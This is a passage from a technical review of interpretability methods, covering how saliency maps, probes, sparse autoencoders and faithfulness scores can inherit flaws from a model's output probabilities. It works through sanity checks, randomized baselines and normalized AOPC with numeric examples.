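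Testing the probe on additional honest answers would not reveal the problem. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfect on conversations with allies, but when rivals replaced the allies in the same conversations, the probes' AUROCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986.

### What would recalibrating the model change?

Halving a model's output logits shows which methods depend on its confidence:

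| Method | Effect of halving the logits | Flaws that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with independent labels | None | Memorization, ambiguous labels, overconfidence on new data |
| Probe for whether the model's answer is correct | None if the model always picks its top token | The same |
| Logit lens | Lower confidence, same top token | Bias from skipping layers |
| Tuned lens, retrained | Lower confidence | Errors in the final prediction |
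| Amnesic probing, accuracy | None | Ceiling, floor and recovery in later layers |
| Amnesic probing, KL divergence | Different effect sizes | Recovery in later layers |
| Comparing answer probabilities | Different probabilities, sometimes a different winner | Competition between wordings |

If the model samples its answers, halving the logits changes which answers it gives, and so changes the labels for a correctness probe. Halving the logits can also change which of several possible answers is most probable when they contain more than one token, because the model applies the softmax separately at each token and a longer answer can lose probability at every step.

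## Do sanity checks and faithfulness scores detect inherited flaws?

Sanity checks rarely reveal a flaw that an explanation method inherits from the output score, and faithfulness scores often have the same flaw. These are the two main ways researchers test explanation methods. In a sanity check, they alter the network and see whether the explanation changes. To compute a faithfulness score, they remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output falls.

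### Randomizing the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the two best-known sanity checks. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, and redrew the heatmap at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. That network does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels. If a method produces the same heatmap for a CT scan whether the network learned real or random diagnoses, the heatmap can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

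They compared maps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the attributions, and by the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. *Guided backpropagation*, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network or training data. The results for integrated gradients were mixed. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of an Inception network had been randomized, but the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

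### What does a pass show?

Passing both sanity checks shows that the explanation depends on what the network learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be uninformative in practice.

An explanation with an inherited flaw will usually pass a sanity check that randomizes the model's weights, because the output score depends on the weights too. For example, randomizing the weights of the two-feature model might change its log-odds from 4A + 2B to −0.3A + 0.5B. The table shows how far the probability drops when we remove A or B from the full input.

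| | Learned weights (A, B) | Random weights (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.117, 0.016 | −0.073, 0.124 |
| T = 2 | 0.222, 0.072 | −0.037, 0.062 |

The order reverses at both temperatures, so the explanation passes the test at both. If the model is overconfident at T = 1 and calibrated at T = 2, the test does not detect the difference.

A saturated explanation can pass a sanity check just as easily. In DeepLIFT's two-input network, h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂) and y = 1 − h, so both gradients of y are zero when both inputs are 1. If random weights change h to max(0, 0.3 + 0.8i₁ − 0.5i₂), the gradients at the same inputs become −0.8 and 0.5. The explanation passes because it changes with the weights, even though it was zero for both inputs in the network we wanted to explain.

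*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) argues that methods such as occlusion pass the sanity checks in principle, since they rely only on the model's confidence scores. But this reliance also exposes them to saturation and overconfidence.

### Do the results depend on the task?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that Adebayo and colleagues' results may reflect the images more than the methods. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may preserve enough of the image for its map to highlight the digit too. The two maps then look alike even if the method responds to the weights.

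They therefore designed tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. In another, they put two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to name only the one from a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one. On these tasks, it passed the test as clearly as plain gradients did.

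This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model. However, the evidence is a visual comparison of example images, and it doesn't help someone explain an ordinary photograph, where the map may still barely respond to the weights. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that the tests may be too weak to distinguish between methods once researchers choose the tasks carefully.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues found a simpler reason for the mixed results of integrated gradients. The factor x − x′ in the method's formula contains the outline of the bird and doesn't depend on the weights. When they left this factor out, the SSIM between the maps before and after randomization fell by almost half, and the maps looked random from the third randomized layer onwards.

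With text, the factor made little difference. For a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the median similarity between explanations before and after randomization was close to zero with or without the factor. A word's score is a sum over all the dimensions of its embedding, where positive and negative values tend to cancel, and embeddings don't have visible outlines. They measured similarity differently for text, so the sizes of the two effects aren't directly comparable. They recommend looking at explanations both with and without the factor, although without it the attributions no longer sum to the change in output.

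### Revised tests can reward noise and saturation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified two further problems. One is that a map of pure noise does extremely well. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is small and the test registers a large change. This favours gradient methods, whose maps are often noisy. The noise that integrated gradients accumulates where the output is flat should therefore improve its result, even though that noise is a symptom of saturation.

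The other problem is that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation beat plain and integrated gradients in an occlusion test, although it did worse than both under randomization. This is a reason not to reject a method on the randomization test alone. However, the occlusion test recorded softmax probabilities, so it isn't independent evidence about flaws in those probabilities.

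Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions to these checks. The first randomizes the network from the bottom up and averages each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps. This made gradient methods look worse and slightly narrowed the largest gap in SSIM between methods, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on a VGG-16 network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18.

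The second revision avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attribution values of each map into bins, calculates the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and scores the method by

(ξ after full randomization − ξ before) / ξ before

A faithful map should become more complex when the network is random, so a higher score is better. But a saturated output can produce a simple map too. Suppose a two-class model has eight features that add 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 4 to the log-odds. Removing them one at a time gives evenly spaced effects in log-odds, but in probability most of the effects bunch together near the bottom of the range. With random weights the model is unsure, so both scores give maps of nearly the same shape. Say their entropy is 1.8:

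| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy before (eight bins) | 2.08 | 1.39 |
| Entropy after | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Score | −0.13 | 0.30 |

In this made-up case, the test prefers the map that saturation has distorted.

### Random baselines for language models

Researchers have recently applied the randomization test to methods for finding concepts inside language models. One popular tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers hope that each direction represents one concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on both trained language models and ones with random weights. In many settings, the two groups of autoencoders scored similarly on how accurately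 they reconstructed the activations and how easily another language model could describe their directions.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the autoencoder instead and left the language model unchanged. In their most successful baseline, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing specific facts in the model's answers, while full training scored 0.90 and 0.72.

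They conclude that current scores can't establish that features are meaningful. That is fair, but the baseline isn't very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any concept it needs to represent, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of 0.02. When the directions were completely frozen, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variance explained by one type of autoencoder fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

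Their other experiment is more convincing because they knew which directions the autoencoders should recover. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 directions, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on those activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%.

Comparing a trained model with a copy that has random weights distinguishes some methods' results from chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in the individual dimensions of three language models. For Qwen 3.5-4B, the average score was 0.801 in the trained model and 0.608 in the random copy. None of the 175 features tested reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in the random copy of Qwen, but 11 did in the random copy of Mistral 7B.

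*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons routine. Its title refers to researchers who scanned a dead salmon's brain and, using a standard analysis, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper similarly shows that a probe on a randomly initialized BERT can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. It recommends repeating the whole analysis on randomized networks and counting how often the result is as strong as the real one. With 20 such networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

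This is a good test of whether a finding requires a trained network. The paper also suggests comparisons that need less compute, such as randomizing one block of layers, rotating the hidden states or using a partly trained model. But changing only the temperature isolates the output score, which none of these comparisons does.

### Changing the network but not its predictions

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, built pairs of networks that make identical predictions. They added a constant vector m to every input and subtracted its effect from the first layer's bias:

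new bias = old bias − wᵀm

Each unit in the first layer then receives the same total as before, so all later activations and outputs are unchanged. They argue that the explanation should also stay the same, a requirement they call *input invariance*.

A linear model with weights 3 and 2 shows how a method can fail. For the input (1, 0) and a bias of 0, the output is 3. If we subtract 1 from both inputs and raise the bias to 5 to compensate, the output is still 0 × 3 − 1 × 2 + 5 = 3. The gradients are 3 and 2 in both versions, but multiplying them by the inputs gives (3, 0) in the first and (0, −2) in the second.

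One test on MNIST shifted the pixel range from 0–1 to −1–0. Plain gradients passed, and so did guided backpropagation, even though it hardly changes when the model's weights are randomized. Gradient times input failed. Integrated gradients failed with an all-zero baseline but passed with a black image as the baseline. When the shift was a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant shade, the pattern appeared in the attributions with both baselines.

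Integrated gradients can reasonably be defended against this test. A baseline of zero is black in the first pixel range and white in the second, so keeping it at zero means comparing the input with a different image. If we shift the baseline along with the data, x − x′ stays the same and so does every attribution, even with the checkerboard shift. The test therefore shows that we need to consider what a baseline represents as well as its numerical value.

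Input invariance can expose an explanation's dependence on an arbitrary encoding, but it can't expose saturation or overconfidence, because both networks have the same outputs and therefore the same flaw. The idea is still useful if we change something else:

| Change to the network | What stays the same | What a different explanation reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the inputs and adjust the bias | All outputs | Dependence on the encoding or baseline |
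| Add one function of the input to every logit | All probabilities | Dependence on the arbitrary part of a logit |
| Change the temperature | The top answer for each input | Dependence on the model's confidence |

Lerma and Lucas's altered VGG19, whose heatmaps moved to the corner, belongs in the second row, and Decker and colleagues' recalibration experiments belong in the third.

A test that holds only the labels fixed is harder to interpret. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compares explanations across language models fine-tuned with different random seeds, 200 for each dataset. It keeps only models of similar accuracy and texts that they all label the same way. The models' probabilities can still differ, so some of the variation in the explanations could come from differences in confidence alone.

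### Removing the top-ranked features

Faithfulness scores test a ranking more directly. For an input x with N features, comprehensiveness removes them in order of importance and averages the fall in the output f:

(1/N) · Σ_i [f(x) − f(x without the top i features)]

Sufficiency removes all but the top-ranked features, and a smaller fall in the model's output is better. Deletion scores for images work much like comprehensiveness, while insertion scores restore the top-ranked pixels to a blurred image.

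The output f is usually the probability of the predicted class, and many explanations measure that same probability. Consider the cat photograph whose most important feature was the ears at T = 1 and the tail at T = 2. Suppose these are its only two features and that covering both makes all three animals equally likely. This gives the following comprehensiveness scores:

| Ranking | Scored at T = 1 | Scored at T = 2 |
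|---|---|---|
| Ears first (the explanation at T = 1) | 0.496 | 0.318 |
| Tail first (the explanation at T = 2) | 0.482 | 0.344 |

Each explanation outscores the others when we score at its own temperature. If the model is overconfident at T = 1, the explanation and its score are both based on the same inflated probabilities, so a high score shows only that the explanation matches those probabilities.

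Sufficiency is vulnerable to models that stay confident on fragments. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, give the formula

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(top words only))

where higher is better. In Feng and colleagues' Tesla example, the model was more confident when it saw only "did" than when it saw the whole question. An explanation that names "did" as the only important word would therefore get a perfect 1, whether the model really needs so little of the question or is just overconfident on fragments.

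Zhao and Aletras tried to make the inputs less unfamiliar by removing words only partially. They randomly set some elements of each word's embedding to zero, and the word's importance determined how many. To compare the scores, they measured how often a real explanation beat a random one on the same text. Across four datasets and five explanation methods, partial removal raised this share from 39% to 53% for comprehensiveness and from 35% to 46% for sufficiency.

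The best of these figures is barely above one half, the share that a score that ignored the explanations would get if it never produced ties. Ties can occur because the formula turns every rise in probability into zero, and they count against the score here. Shares below one half therefore don't necessarily mean that random explanations did better. The comparison also assumes that real explanations are more faithful than random ones, which is what faithfulness scores are supposed to establish.

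### One perfect explanation, two scores

Comparing faithfulness scores across models creates another problem. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate it with two linear models, for which the correct attributions are simply the weights. (AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall that comprehensiveness and sufficiency both use.) The features are all 1 and the output is 1 in both models:

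| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |
| Total fall after each removal, top feature first | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1 | 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The explanation is perfect for both models, but it scores better on the second because that model relies mostly on one feature. Interactions between features also affect the score. If either of two features is enough on its own, removing the first has no effect, which lowers the best possible comprehensiveness.

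Their solution is to search for the orders of removal that give the highest and lowest scores for each model and input, and then rescale:

normalized score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

(The formula in the paper subtracts the highest score in the numerator, but its algorithm uses the version above.) Both linear models now get a comprehensiveness of 1.

The limits differed between real models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be near the maximum for the first but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight explanation methods on five datasets. Normalizing the scores often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it seldom changed the order of the methods within one model. For comprehensiveness on AG-News, a set of news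 articles, the rank correlation between the original and normalized scores was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared models using the original scores.

Normalizing also corrects for some effects of the model's confidence on the score. In the two-feature model, removing A before B gives a comprehensiveness of 0.307 at T = 1 and 0.337 at T = 2, although the weights and the ranking are the same. Both scores become 1 after normalizing, because no other order does better at either temperature.

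But it can't correct a ranking that depends on the temperature, and it can hide how small the original difference was. Two features have only two possible orders, so the better order scores 1 and the other scores 0. For the cat photograph, the ears-first order would score 1 at T = 1 and 0 at T = 2, even though the two orders' original scores differed by less than 0.03 at each temperature.

### What does a fall in the logit measure?

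Some researchers record the logit in these tests to avoid saturation. Srinivas and Fleuret object to this on the same grounds as they objected to logit gradients. If the logits define an implicit density of images, then for a damaged image x̃,

z_c(x̃) − z_c(x) = log [p(x̃ | class c) / p(x | class c)]

The test therefore measures how much less typical of its class the image becomes under the network's implicit density. This can be very different from the drop in the probability that the network assigns to the class.

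In the network with 4s added to every logit, the cat logit is 3w + 2e + 4s, so removing the sky lowers it by 4, more than removing the whiskers or the ears. Ranking the sky first therefore gives a higher comprehensiveness, (4 + 7 + 9)/3 = 6.67, than ranking it last, (3 + 5 + 9)/3 = 5.67, even though removing the sky never changes any of the probabilities.

Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy instead. Both measures remove the arbitrary part of the logit, but probability reintroduces saturation. Differences as small as the one in the clearer cat photograph hardly affect an average over many images. The log-odds would avoid both the arbitrary part and saturation, but the model would still behave unreliably on damaged inputs.

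### Checks that don't use the suspect output

The following table shows how three properties of the original model affect different checks, assuming that the ranking under test stays the same.

| Check | Does a shift shared by all logits matter? | Does temperature matter? | Does it rely on the original model's output for damaged inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit | Yes | Only for the scale | Yes |
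| Fall in probability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fall in log-odds | No | Only for the scale with two classes, otherwise yes | Yes |
| Whether the top answer changes | No | No | Yes |
| Accuracy after removal and retraining | No | No | No |
| Agreement with a known answer | No | No | No |

Counting changes in the top answer is the easiest way to keep the model's confidence out of the check. But it misses any feature that moves the model towards another answer without changing the top one, and Edin and colleagues suspect that it also favours models that rely on few features. Retraining after deleting pixels or documents removes the original output from the check entirely, but it means testing a different model.

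The best check is to compare an explanation with a known answer, where one is available. The experiment's design supplies that answer, such as the weights of a linear model, the directions used to generate artificial activations, or the espresso that determines the label. In the espresso task, a method that highlights the baboon is probably wrong, however confident the network is. But the network may not have solved the task as intended. The network in Yona and Greenfeld's experiment was right about 77% of the time, so it may have relied on the baboon in some photographs. Artificial tasks also need to reproduce the flaw being tested. A method may find the espresso when the network's predicted probability is 0.7, but its scores may still shrink when the probability is 0.9999, so the tests should include predictions as confident as the ones we want to explain.
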